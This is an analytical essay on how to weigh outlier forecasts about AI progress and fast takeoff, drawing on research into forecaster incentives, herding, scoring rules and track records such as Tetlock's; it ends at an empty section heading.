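In one online discussion, Robin Hanson pointed believers in fast takeoff to the sceptical 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He added that most economists he had talked to were sceptical too, "much more so than I". He wrote that it seemed "a bit biased" to dismiss such people because they hadn't read enough of the believers' writings or attended their events. Hanson therefore knew he was less sceptical than most of the economists he had talked to, even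 as he argued that the sceptics deserved a hearing.

One reply was that people should check whether a philosopher or an economist had learned the basics of what AGI researchers know before giving weight to that expert's probability. Someone objected that the believers had already excluded AGI researchers, and that also excluding people who hadn't read much about AGI would leave only amateurs like the believers. A further reply was that a very strict standard would indeed leave too few opinions, with too little variety among them, but that it was still reasonable to ignore anyone who said AI would never do something it could already do. Another participant asked whether the economists doubted that advanced AI would arrive, that very rapid economic growth would follow, or that the gains would be local.

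The believers plainly knew they were in a minority, and they explained this by saying that the sceptics had not studied the subject. That may have been true of some economists. It fits the AAAI panel less well because, according to its interim report, participants had reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion. They may not have reviewed them closely, but the believers would have needed to show what the panel had missed. The question about what the economists doubted was more helpful, because people can't explain a disagreement until they know which claim it is about.

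Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT who expected more from AI than most of the others, gave a fuller account of the people who disagreed with him. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He thought this was understandable for anyone who followed AI through headlines, since they would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with AI always about thirty years away. He claimed that the industry had recently switched from overstating its progress to understating it, which he admitted was unusual. A sceptic could recognise their own view in this account and would know which claim to dispute.

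People can also know that their view is unusual in one group but overlook how common it is in another. Caviola and Saad invited participants to describe any unconventional views that might explain why their answers differed from other people's. One listed the view that AGI had less than a 50% chance of arriving in the next two decades. That view may have been unusual among the participants, most of whom had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, but it was close to that of AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median forecast for machines doing every task was 2047. Another participant did distinguish between groups, expecting to agree with other effective altruists but to differ greatly from the median person in a wealthy country.

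### What awareness is worth

An author who wrongly believes that most experts agree with them can't have considered why those experts disagree, so their argument needs a more careful check, particularly for objections that a specialist would raise immediately. An author who correctly predicts the experts' median forecast and can give the experts' reasons for it has at least considered the disagreement, but that doesn't settle whether they should change their mind.

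Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other participants' forecasts in the XPT, but worse at predicting progress on four AI benchmarks whose results later became known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved, compared with 24.6% for experts.

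Understanding the other side's arguments in depth doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views of AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other. Since their forecasts stayed so far apart, at least one group must have been far from the best estimate the evidence allowed.

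The study also bears on the believers' reply to Hanson. If sceptics disagree mainly because they haven't studied the subject, studying it should change their views, but these sceptics' views hardly changed. The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. Even so, an author who blames the disagreement on ignorance needs to explain why well-informed sceptics remain unconvinced.

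## Why unusual forecasts are made and survive

A forecaster who knows that most experts disagree may have good reasons for keeping the forecast, or may be responding to pressures that have little to do with whether it is true. To tell which, it helps to ask what would have led someone to make the forecast, and others to repeat it, even if it were false. If ordinary causes would have produced it anyway, the fact that someone made it is little evidence for it, and the same reasoning applies to the consensus.

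### The most extreme of many honest guesses

Suppose 100 people estimate when a technology will arrive. Their errors are independent and unbiased, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. The earliest of the 100 dates will on average be about 25 years too early, because the lowest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. With 1,000 people, it would be about 32 years too early. The person with the earliest date was as careful as everyone else, but readers hear about that date because it makes a better headline than an ordinary one.

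How much to correct for this depends on how the forecast reached the reader. The forecast needs no correction if the reader chose the forecaster before knowing their answer, but it needs a large one if a journalist found it by looking for the boldest view. The best remedy is to find all 100 answers, since their average would typically be off by only about a year, provided their errors are independent. If all 100 people extended the same misleading trend, the average would be as wrong as the trend.

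Selection also favours the most sweeping dismissals of AI. Similarly, the arguments that circulate are the most persuasive of many, and may not be the soundest. But a reader can check an argument step by step, which isn't possible with a date given without an argument.

### Paying for publicity

Economists have studied the incentives of professional forecasters closely, helped by being able to check forecasts of growth and interest rates within a year or so. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) asked why forecasters publish anything other than the average of the published forecasts, which everyone can look up and which is more accurate than almost any individual forecaster. In their model, employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for publicity. The publicity goes to whoever gets the number right, and forecasters who tie share it.

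Suppose 100 forecasters all agree that next year's growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 10% chance each of being 0% or 4%. If employers pay only for accuracy, all 100 will forecast 2%. But some will choose other numbers if employers pay only for publicity, which works like a prize shared by everyone who forecasts correctly. When all 100 forecast 2%, each has a 40% chance of winning a hundredth of the prize, which is worth 0.4% of it on average. A forecaster who switched to 4% would have a 10% chance of winning the whole prize, which is worth 25 times as much.

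Forecasters therefore keep switching until nobody can gain by switching. Then 40 forecast 2%, 20 forecast 1%, 20 forecast 3%, and 10 give each of the two extremes. The profession looks badly divided, although all 100 forecasters believe the same thing.

If employers reward both accuracy and publicity, forecasts cluster more tightly, and the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity take the extreme positions. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Independent forecasters, who had the most to gain from press coverage, strayed furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial corporations stayed closest. Over the whole period, the consensus beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms beat it in the first ten years and ten in the next nine, but no firm did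 so in both periods.

These results are consistent with the publicity model but do not prove it. People who set up on their own may trust their own judgement more, and Laster and colleagues acknowledge overconfidence as an alternative explanation.

### When boldness pays and when caution does

In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) compare two ways of rewarding forecasters who share some public information and each have private evidence. If the public information points to a technology arriving in 2050, one forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight, that forecaster's honest forecast is 2040.

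In a winner-takes-all contest with many entrants, the forecaster can do better than 2040. Moving a little earlier hardly reduces the chance of being right, because a bell curve is almost flat at its peak. It does reduce the number of people who would share the prize, because the other entrants cluster nearer 2050. Once everyone reasons this way, each gives their own evidence a weight of

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

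where τ is the precision of the private evidence and ν the precision of the public information (precision is one divided by the variance). When the two are equal, the weight is about 62% instead of the honest 50%, and the forecast becomes 2038.

Now suppose there is no contest, and the forecaster just wants to seem well informed. The audience will eventually compare the outcome with the evidence it thinks the forecaster had. If it takes forecasts at face value, it will infer from a forecast of 2040 that the evidence pointed to 2030. But the forecaster expects the technology in 2040, so evidence pointing to 2030 will probably look ten years off. The forecaster would seem better informed if the audience thought the evidence pointed to 2040, and can give that impression by announcing 2045.

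If forecasters shade their forecasts towards the public view, an alert audience will allow for it. Forecasts then stop leaning that way, but they also become less precise. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) explain in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* that a forecaster who cares only about reputation can then credibly convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. The most such a forecaster can credibly say may be "sooner than most people think".

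Both models assume that forecasters are around to be rewarded or embarrassed when the outcome is known, but few people forecasting for 2060 will be. They can still get attention or seem odd to colleagues immediately, so both pressures remain and may be stronger without an outcome to check them. It is hard to tell from theory which pressure is stronger. Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody ever learned the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation would repeat the public view. They also note that forecasters who know how good their own evidence is have a reason to exaggerate, because an extreme forecast suggests strong evidence.

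### Why the consensus can be wrong

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why managers may copy one another's investments and ignore their own information. In Moreno de Barreda's summary of the model (*Reputational Herding*, 2011), able managers see pieces of the same truth, while poor ones see unrelated noise, so two able managers will usually agree. If the second manager to decide goes against the first, observers will suspect that at least one of them is poor. If both invest and lose money, observers may conclude that both are able but were unlucky. The second manager is therefore safer copying the first, even when their own evidence points the other way. Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment on the paper showed that such herding doesn't usually depend on able managers seeing the same truth.

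If experts on a panel herd in this way, a hundred similar forecasts could rest on the evidence of the first few people who spoke. An economist who privately gives fast takeoff a 20% chance might say 2% in public, because being wrong along with everyone else does little harm to a reputation.

A consensus can be too cautious even when everyone is honest and independent. Suppose 100 experts all start from a public expectation of 2050, each has separate evidence as good as the public information, and that evidence points on average to 2030. Each expert gives the two equal weight, so their average forecast is 2040. Someone who could see all 100 pieces of evidence would give the public expectation a weight of only 1/101 and forecast about 2030. Averaging the forecasts counts the shared starting point 100 times, as Marinovic and colleagues show in general form. Real experts read many of the same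 papers, so their evidence overlaps and the error is smaller.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual economic forecasters typically reacted too strongly to their own news, while the consensus forecast moved too little in response to the news they had received on average. Someone with an outlier forecast could therefore be right that the expert consensus changes too slowly and still be overreacting.

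### What economic forecasters actually do

If these pressures matter, forecasters might make bold forecasts when young to get noticed and then turn cautious, or start cautiously and become bolder once established. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, tested these possibilities and found that older, more established forecasters were bolder and less accurate.

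*The Numbers Game* (University of Chicago Magazine, 1996) describes Lamont's study of year-end forecasts in *Business Week* from 1971 to 1992 by 118 economists and 15 econometric models. With each extra ten years of experience, growth forecasts were another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus, a noticeable gap when growth is often only 2% or 3%. The change was concentrated among 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names, while people who stayed with one employer changed little. Lamont thought clients were often paying for the story that came with the number: "You could be a bad forecaster but still be a very popular guy."

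Two other surveys don't show the effect of experience, but one of them does show the effect of having one's name on the firm. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicted the finding about experience, using a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia that doesn't publish forecasters' names. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey, which does, and found that forecasters moved slightly closer to the average over time. But forecasters whose firms were named after them strayed 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average on interest rates than others did.

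By one estimate, boldness seems to be more common than herding among these economists. Marinovic and colleagues calculated that *Business Week*'s forecasters gave their private information a weight of 27%, about twice the 13% that would have made their forecasts most accurate. A desire for publicity would explain this, but the researchers also found that forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey were even more spread out. Perhaps forecasters send that survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication, or perhaps they are overconfident and would exaggerate even when anonymous.

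Some forecasters also gain from skewing their forecasts in one direction. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts of company earnings gave too much weight to their private information on average. They did this more when their forecasts were more favorable than the consensus, and sometimes gave that information too little weight when their forecasts were less favorable. Someone whose employer sells AI may have a similar incentive to forecast rapid progress, although the effect may not be the same size.

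### After the date has passed

A forecast for 2060 can't fail before 2060, so its author can get decades of attention with little risk of being proven wrong. The author may be sincere, since some technologies take that long. One way to test such a forecast earlier is to name a milestone that should come first, as Sandberg and Bostrom did with emulations of simple mammals. A long delay in emulating those mammals would count against their date for human emulation.

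When a predicted date comes closer, the forecaster can move it. Critics often say that predicted dates for AI stay the same distance ahead. This can result from a consistent forecast, although it looks like an evasion. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance each year until it happens. Their median date is always between six and seven years away, so it moves a year later with every uneventful year. But if 10% were right, there would be only a 12% chance of 20 uneventful years in a row, so after that long they should suspect that the figure was too high.

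Revising a predicted date both earlier and later, for reasons other people can check, is more reassuring than repeatedly postponing it. Kokotajlo, for example, has moved his dates in both directions.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock recorded how political experts explained their failed forecasts. Some said they had been almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which they thought had nearly succeeded. Others said that only the timing was off, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that the conditions for their forecast had never been met. A few said they had made the right mistake, because underestimating a threat would have been worse. These experts kept much of their confidence in the views behind the failed forecasts. Experts whose forecasts had come true seldom said they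 had almost been wrong.

Any of these defences may be correct in a particular case. Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point, so giving them an even chance was a reasonable forecast. A defence is fair if the forecaster allowed for it beforehand. Lifland and colleagues could fairly appeal to a deliberate slowdown, because they had made its absence a condition of their forecast. If there is no slowdown and no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, forecasters could fairly say that only the timing was off if they had put a good share of the probability on later years, but not if they had been nearly certain of 2027.

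A sceptic who says that AI will never manage a certain task can also decide, once AI does it, that the task never required intelligence. To prevent this, a reader can ask the sceptic in advance which achievement would change their mind.

### Vivid detail

Detail can also make a forecast more convincing than it should be. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

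Professional analysts made the same kind of error at a forecasting conference in 1982. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%. The invasion gave people a reason to imagine the break, so the combination seemed more likely than a break for any reason, even though the latter includes a break after an invasion.

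Critics of the Linda experiment argue that students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That explanation works less well for the analysts, because each saw only one version of the question. However, in another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people made the error when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description.

*AI 2027* supplies this kind of detail about fast takeoff, and *The Age of Em* does so about emulation. A story about investors losing patience and data centres standing empty can likewise make a slowdown seem more likely. Readers can protect themselves by writing down a probability for the event alone before and after reading. If the second is higher, they should ask what they learned. A story may justify a higher probability if it points out a route to the outcome that they had overlooked, but not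 if it only helps them picture a route they already knew about.

### Respectable reasons

Sometimes an unusual forecast survives because nobody has properly answered the argument for it. A critic who says only that earlier predictions of thinking machines failed gives a reason to be cautious about fast takeoff, but doesn't address whether AI can keep finding improvements as they get harder to find. Likewise, calling brain emulation absurd doesn't show that the fine detail Sandberg and Bostrom would leave out matters. Specialists often ignore arguments they think are hopeless, so the lack of a good reply doesn't prove an argument sound, though readers can't count their silence as a refutation either.

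The experts may also know a neighbouring subject without having studied the one being forecast. The AI researchers' inconsistent survey answers suggest that many of them haven't studied when human-level AI will arrive. If so, their median forecast deserves less deference than an expert median usually does. An outlier's claim that the experts secretly agree with the outlier also deserves less weight.

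Finally, an unlikely event can deserve attention if its effects would be large enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave an average chance of 14% to a scenario for 2030 in which AI outperforms all software engineers and works at the level of highly competent chief executives. An economist who agreed with that average could still spend a whole career preparing for the scenario. People often mistake such a person for an outlier because they hear how much the person talks about the event and don't ask how likely the person thinks it is. Forecasts go wrong when people treat the size of an event as a reason to think it probable.

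Each explanation for a forecast's survival leads one to expect different things:

| What may be keeping the forecast alive | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Selection of extremes | Many similar forecasters with ordinary dates whom nobody quotes |
| Publicity | Bolder forecasts in public than in private, or than in bets with the forecaster's own money |
| Vivid detail | Much less support when people see only the bare event |
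| Defences after failure | Excuses that nobody mentioned beforehand and that the forecaster never applies to successes |
| An unanswered argument | Critics who dismiss the conclusion without disputing a particular step |
| Experts who have not studied the question | Experts who move towards the forecast once they study it |
| A small chance of a large event | A low stated probability that stays the same for every audience |

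More than one of these explanations can apply to the same forecast. The consensus may be unreliable if forecasters are bolder in private than in public, or if the median keeps moving in the same direction. If people can predict which way a panel's median will move next, the panel should have already adjusted its forecasts.

### What a motive can and cannot show

Knowing why someone holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A mathematician's proof is no less valid if she published it out of vanity. But a motive can change how much to trust someone's word, and we can calculate by how much with simple arithmetic.

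Suppose a reader gives a forecast a 10% chance, and then a well-informed person endorses it. If that person would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, the endorsement multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to about 31%. Suppose the reader then learns that the person earns a living from such endorsements and would give one 80% of the time either way. The endorsement is then no evidence either way, so the probability returns to 10%. It doesn't fall below 10%, because the reader has lost a reason to believe the forecast without gaining a reason to disbelieve it. Similarly, learning that experts herd makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence for the view they reject.

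Motives therefore matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word. If an employee of an AI company reports that its unreleased models have doubled the speed of its research, the employee's stake in the company is a good reason for doubt. But outsiders can check the employee's argument that faster research would lead to an intelligence explosion.

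## What a track record can show about a forecaster

When outsiders have to take a forecaster's word, the forecaster's past forecasts are usually better evidence than their motives. But a record is only useful if someone scores every forecast by the same rule and compares the scores with those of a simple method. Few outlier forecasters have a record like that. Many are known for one striking success, which can be a sign of poor judgement.

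### Two ways to score a probability

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened (p if the event happened, 1 − p if it didn't). Lower scores are better under both rules, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across their questions.

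Suppose two people forecast whether an AI system will pass a particular exam by the end of the year. One says 90% and the other says 60%.

| Forecast | Brier score if it passes | Brier score if it fails | Logarithmic score if it passes | Logarithmic score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The bolder forecaster's Brier score is 0.15 better if the system passes and 0.45 worse if it fails. So 90% is the better forecast on average only if the true chance of passing is above 75%.

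Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they really believe (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, *Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015). Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 for saying so and a worse score, 0.25, for exaggerating to 90%. Exaggeration may still bring the forecaster publicity.

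The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event happens that a forecaster had almost ruled out. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8. A forecast of exactly 0% would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore better for judging people who say that something about AI is impossible or close to it.

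### The forecasts a record has to beat

A forecaster's score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Suppose 5% of governments fall in a typical year. Someone who gives every government a 0% chance of falling gets an average Brier score of 0.05, which sounds excellent. A political expert who scores 0.06 on the same questions has done worse than that.

A no-change forecast is a poor baseline for anything that is moving steadily, because a forecaster can beat it and look perceptive just by predicting that the trend will continue. If AI systems' average score on a test rose from 20% to 40% last year, the no-change forecast for next year is 40%, while continuing the trend gives 60%. If the result is 62%, a forecaster who said 52% was much closer than the no-change forecast but much further off than the trend forecast.

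Trend continuation is therefore the baseline that matters for most forecasts about AI, but even beating it may not test the right skill. People who forecast a fast takeoff expect progress to speed up sharply once AI does the research. A forecaster could beat the baseline for years by adjusting trends slightly, yet be unable to tell when a trend will change sharply. Sandberg and Bostrom dated brain emulation by extending trends in computer prices, so the computing part of their forecast is itself a trend baseline. If computer prices fall on schedule, that will be evidence for the trend, but little evidence that they correctly judged how much detail an emulation needs.

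### Why a famous success can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign that someone forecasts badly. They supported this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and a set of published economic forecasts. Yet people tend to seek out whoever foresaw the last big surprise.

In the model, extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information will seldom predict one. People who overreact to a hint or a hunch predict them often, so they are more likely to have predicted the ones that happen. As an invented example, suppose buyers' scores for new products average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Before each launch, forecasters see a hint equal to the product's eventual score plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 10. If the hint is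 130, a forecaster who overreacts will predict 130, but the best forecast is 115, because on average half of the hint's distance from 100 is error.

Suppose a product turns out to be a hit and scores 123. The careful forecaster will have predicted a score above 120 only if the hint was above 140, which had less than a 5% chance. The forecaster who overreacts needed a hint above only 120, which had a 62% chance, and is therefore far more likely to have predicted the hit. But the overreacting forecaster's average squared error across all products is twice the careful forecaster's, and about four in five of their predictions of scores above 120 are wrong.

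The laboratory experiments gave results consistent with this. Denrell (2013) said in an interview about the research, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that people who made wild bets that succeeded were remembered for them but were the worst predictors on average. According to Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, the participants who made wild predictions were more tolerant of risk and of standing apart from others. This suggests that the pattern can arise without publicity, although publicity may add to it outside the laboratory.

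The economic forecasts came from a regular *Wall Street Journal* survey of about 50 economists. Keohane (2011) explains in *That guy who called the big one?* that Denrell and Fang used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted one as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. For example, if the average inflation forecast was 2%, a forecast of 2.4% counted as extreme. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The economist with the most correct extreme calls, six, "had, by far, the worst forecasting record". According to Denrell, this economist's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

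Sung Won Sohn, the head of a bank, was one of the survey's winners. He visited a company in California that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, decided people must have money to spend, and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005. Most other economists expected inflation to fall. Sohn was right and took first place, but he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings.

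Denrell said he and Fang used this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But some may have had an incentive to make bold ones, since Mitchell and Pearce found that forecasters in the same survey made forecasts further from the average if their firms were named after them. Some of the bold economists may have published forecasts they didn't believe to get attention. Still, whether a forecaster exaggerates from poor judgement or for publicity makes little difference to a reader deciding whom to trust.

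### Is three years of data enough?

Soon after the interview, a contributor to Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, objected that the study covered only three years of forecasts, which were already old. The contributor asked why Denrell and Fang hadn't used more, and suspected they might have picked a period that suited them. The contributor also criticised their measure of success at predicting extremes, which had a correlation of 0.53 with a forecaster's average error, and thought this correlation was partly built into the measure.

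The objection about time is strong. All the economists were forecasting the same economy, so one surprise in inflation could make many of them right or wrong at once. Three years can't have contained many separate surprises, and the economist with six correct calls is only one person.

The objection about the measure is harder to judge. A correct extreme call should reduce a forecaster's average error, which would work against the correlation that Denrell and Fang found. But as the blog describes the measure, a forecast could count as a success just for being more than 20% away from the average forecast when the outcome was too. Someone who predicted 5% inflation when the average forecast was 2% and the outcome was 2.5% would get credit for a hit despite a large error. Cases like this could explain some of the correlation.

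Evidence from other periods supports the study's finding. In Lamont's 22 years of forecasts from *Business Week*, the more established economists were both bolder and less accurate. Stock analysts' extreme forecast revisions have been almost five times less accurate than their modest revisions in the same month. So it seems safe to conclude that bold economic and financial forecasters tend to be less accurate, although the 41.5% figure isn't necessarily typical of people who call extreme events.

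A simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows that judging forecasters only by extreme events can make the worse one look better. They compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with an "extremist" who had the same information but always added a large fixed amount to the forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 compared with 0.67), but among the highest 5% of outcomes it was smaller (1.61 compared with 2.12).

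Lerch and colleagues show that this distortion disappears if we group cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. To judge someone who foresaw a financial crash, we would find every crash they predicted and count how many occurred. Starting with a list of crashes and asking who predicted them favours people who always predict crashes.

### What one correct call is worth

A correct prediction of an extreme event can be evidence that the forecaster is reckless. Suppose 10% of forecasters are reckless and each predicts 60% of the extreme events that occur, while the other 90% are careful and each predicts only 10% of them. Among 1,000 forecasters, 60 of the 100 reckless ones and 90 of the 900 careful ones will have predicted a given event. Of the 150 who predicted it, 60 are reckless, so one correct prediction raises the probability that a forecaster is reckless from 10% to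 40%.

A second correct call, on an unrelated event, would raise the chance that the caller is reckless to 80%. This fits Denrell's remark that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to reflect luck than skill. After only one call, though, the caller is still more likely to be careful than reckless, so a reader who dismissed everyone with a single famous success as reckless would be wrong about most of them.

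The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, 60% to 10%, not on the 50-point difference. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) make this point about success in general in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*. If reckless forecasters predicted every extreme event and careful ones predicted half, the difference would still be 50 points, but one correct prediction would raise the chance that a forecaster is reckless to only 18%.

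The example also leaves out perceptive forecasters, the people readers hope to find. Suppose there are a few, and they correctly predict 60% of extreme events, just as reckless forecasters do. Readers can then tell the two groups apart only by their false alarms. If reckless forecasters predict something extreme on 20% of ordinary occasions and perceptive ones on only 2%, a reckless forecaster has about a 1% chance of getting through 20 ordinary occasions without a false alarm, while a perceptive one has a 67% chance. The most impressive part of an outlier forecaster's record may therefore be the years when they predicted nothing dramatic and nothing dramatic happened.

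Early success can also make later successes less informative. In an example from Denrell and colleagues, a first success brings resources that help less able people more than able ones. The less able group's chance of success rises from 40% to 59.5%, while the able group's rises from 60% to 70%, so a second success is weaker evidence of ability than the first. Similarly, someone known for an early forecast about AI may start hearing from staff at the leading companies, and their next forecasts may be accurate because of what those people tell them. That is a good reason to listen to their next forecast, but it is weaker evidence that they can reason well about 2060, when no insider knows the answer.

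### How long a record has to be

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of similar, independent events a 30% chance and another gives each a 10% chance. An event that happens favours the first forecaster by 3 to 1, because they thought it three times as likely. An event that doesn't happen favours the second by 9 to 7. If 30% is right, about six events in every 20 will happen, and the combined odds in favour of the first forecaster will be

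3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴ ≈ 22 to 1

So it takes about 20 resolved questions to reach odds of 20 to 1. The logarithmic score gives the same answer. The first forecaster can expect to do better on each question by

0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154

and dividing the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.0, by 0.154 gives 19.5. The number of questions needed varies enormously with how much the forecasters disagree:

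| Correct forecast | Rival forecast | Questions needed for odds of about 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 |
| 30% | 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 210 |
| 12% | 10% | 1,400 |

Large disagreements between forecasters can be settled quickly. If a believer in fast takeoff and a sceptic can find a few unrelated events in the next year to which one gives 90% and the other 10%, they will soon have strong evidence about who is better at forecasting such events. Disagreements about small risks are much harder to settle. A record can't directly show whether 1% or 0.1% was the better estimate of the risk of human extinction, because no one will ever see 210 comparable chances of it.

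These figures are averages, and actual results can easily differ by luck. Even if 30% is right, there is about a one in four chance that four or fewer of the 20 events will happen, which would leave the odds at 1.5 to 1 or worse. The 20 to 1 figure also measures only the strength of the evidence, so a reader who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the first forecaster was the better one should end up at about 17%.

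### What makes a record weaker than it looks

Questions about AI are seldom independent. If a forecaster made 20 predictions about this year's AI benchmarks, most of them probably depended on whether progress in general was fast. In the extreme case, all 20 events happen together or not at all. Suppose they all happen, and one forecaster gave each event a 30% chance while another gave each 10%. Treating the events as independent would favour the first forecaster by about 3.5 billion to 1, when the correct figure is 3 to 1. Partial dependence also greatly reduces the evidence a track record provides. By a standard formula for averages, 20 questions with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair provide about as much information as three independent ones.

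Selection can make a record meaningless even when every forecast in it is genuine. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right. That person can publish a perfect record without leaving anything out, and only someone who knows about the other 999 can see that it was luck. A single forecaster can produce a similar effect by making many forecasts and later quoting only the ones that came true.

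Critics can pick out misses in the same way. Keohane describes how the economist Nouriel Roubini warned in 2006 of a housing bust and a deep recession, became famous when they came, and then made several bad forecasts. Roubini said, for instance, that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009 and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year. Oil ended the year at nearly $80, and the index closed above 1,115. These are serious errors, but we can't judge Roubini's accuracy from three or four misses chosen by a journalist any better than from one success chosen by an admirer. We would need to compare all of his forecasts with those other economists made at the time.

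Vague wording lets people decide after the fact whether a forecast came true. If a forecaster predicts that "AI will transform office work within a few years", supporters could later point to the many employees who use AI, while critics could point to the offices that look much as they did before. If a friendly reader would count the forecast as correct 90% of the time when the forecaster understands the subject and 80% of the time when they don't, each success multiplies the odds that the forecaster understands it by only 1.125. It would take about 25 such successes to raise those odds from even to 20 to 1.

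### Tetlock's study of expert judgement

The best-known attempt to build track records for experts began in the 1980s. In 1984, Philip Tetlock was the youngest member of a committee on American–Soviet relations. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he noticed that eminent colleagues made confident predictions that contradicted one another, and that no counterargument changed their minds. He decided to collect experts' forecasts and wait to see whether they came true.

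Over about 20 years, Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible answers: things would stay roughly the same, or there would be more or less of something such as growth or political freedom. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the experts were no more accurate than dart-throwing monkeys would have been, where dart-throwing means giving each answer the same probability. The experts also did worse than simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue. A forecaster's record should be measured against baselines like these.

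Not all the experts performed at the average level. A small group did somewhat better than chance, according to the blog Slate Star Codex's review of one of Tetlock's later books. This group reasoned differently from the rest, and Tetlock called its members foxes, after an ancient Greek saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Foxes drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, while hedgehogs explained most events with one big idea. Shortform, which publishes book summaries, says hedgehogs fitted new information to that idea and ignored whatever didn't fit.

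Hedgehogs were less accurate than foxes and gave more extreme probabilities. They did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. Knowing more about a subject seems to have helped them find reasons for what they already believed. Keohane says that the experts most in demand made bolder and less accurate predictions.

This is worrying for some outlier forecasts, because the argument for fast takeoff centres on one big idea, that AI will speed up its own improvement. But sceptics can be hedgehogs too. Someone who answers every new result in AI by saying that earlier booms ended in disappointment is also using one idea to explain everything. Tetlock's hedgehogs held many different political views but shared a way of reasoning. A reader can check whether a forecaster reasons like this by looking for times when evidence against their big idea made them change a probability, and for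 things they expect that the idea doesn't explain.

The study's results are averages over many people, on questions about politics and economics that mostly resolved within a few years, so they do not show how much to discount a particular hedgehog. A person with one big idea will do very well if the idea is correct and is the main influence on the outcome. The low average suggests that this is rare, which is a reason to want more evidence for the idea itself before accepting a forecast that depends on it.

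### The ideal record

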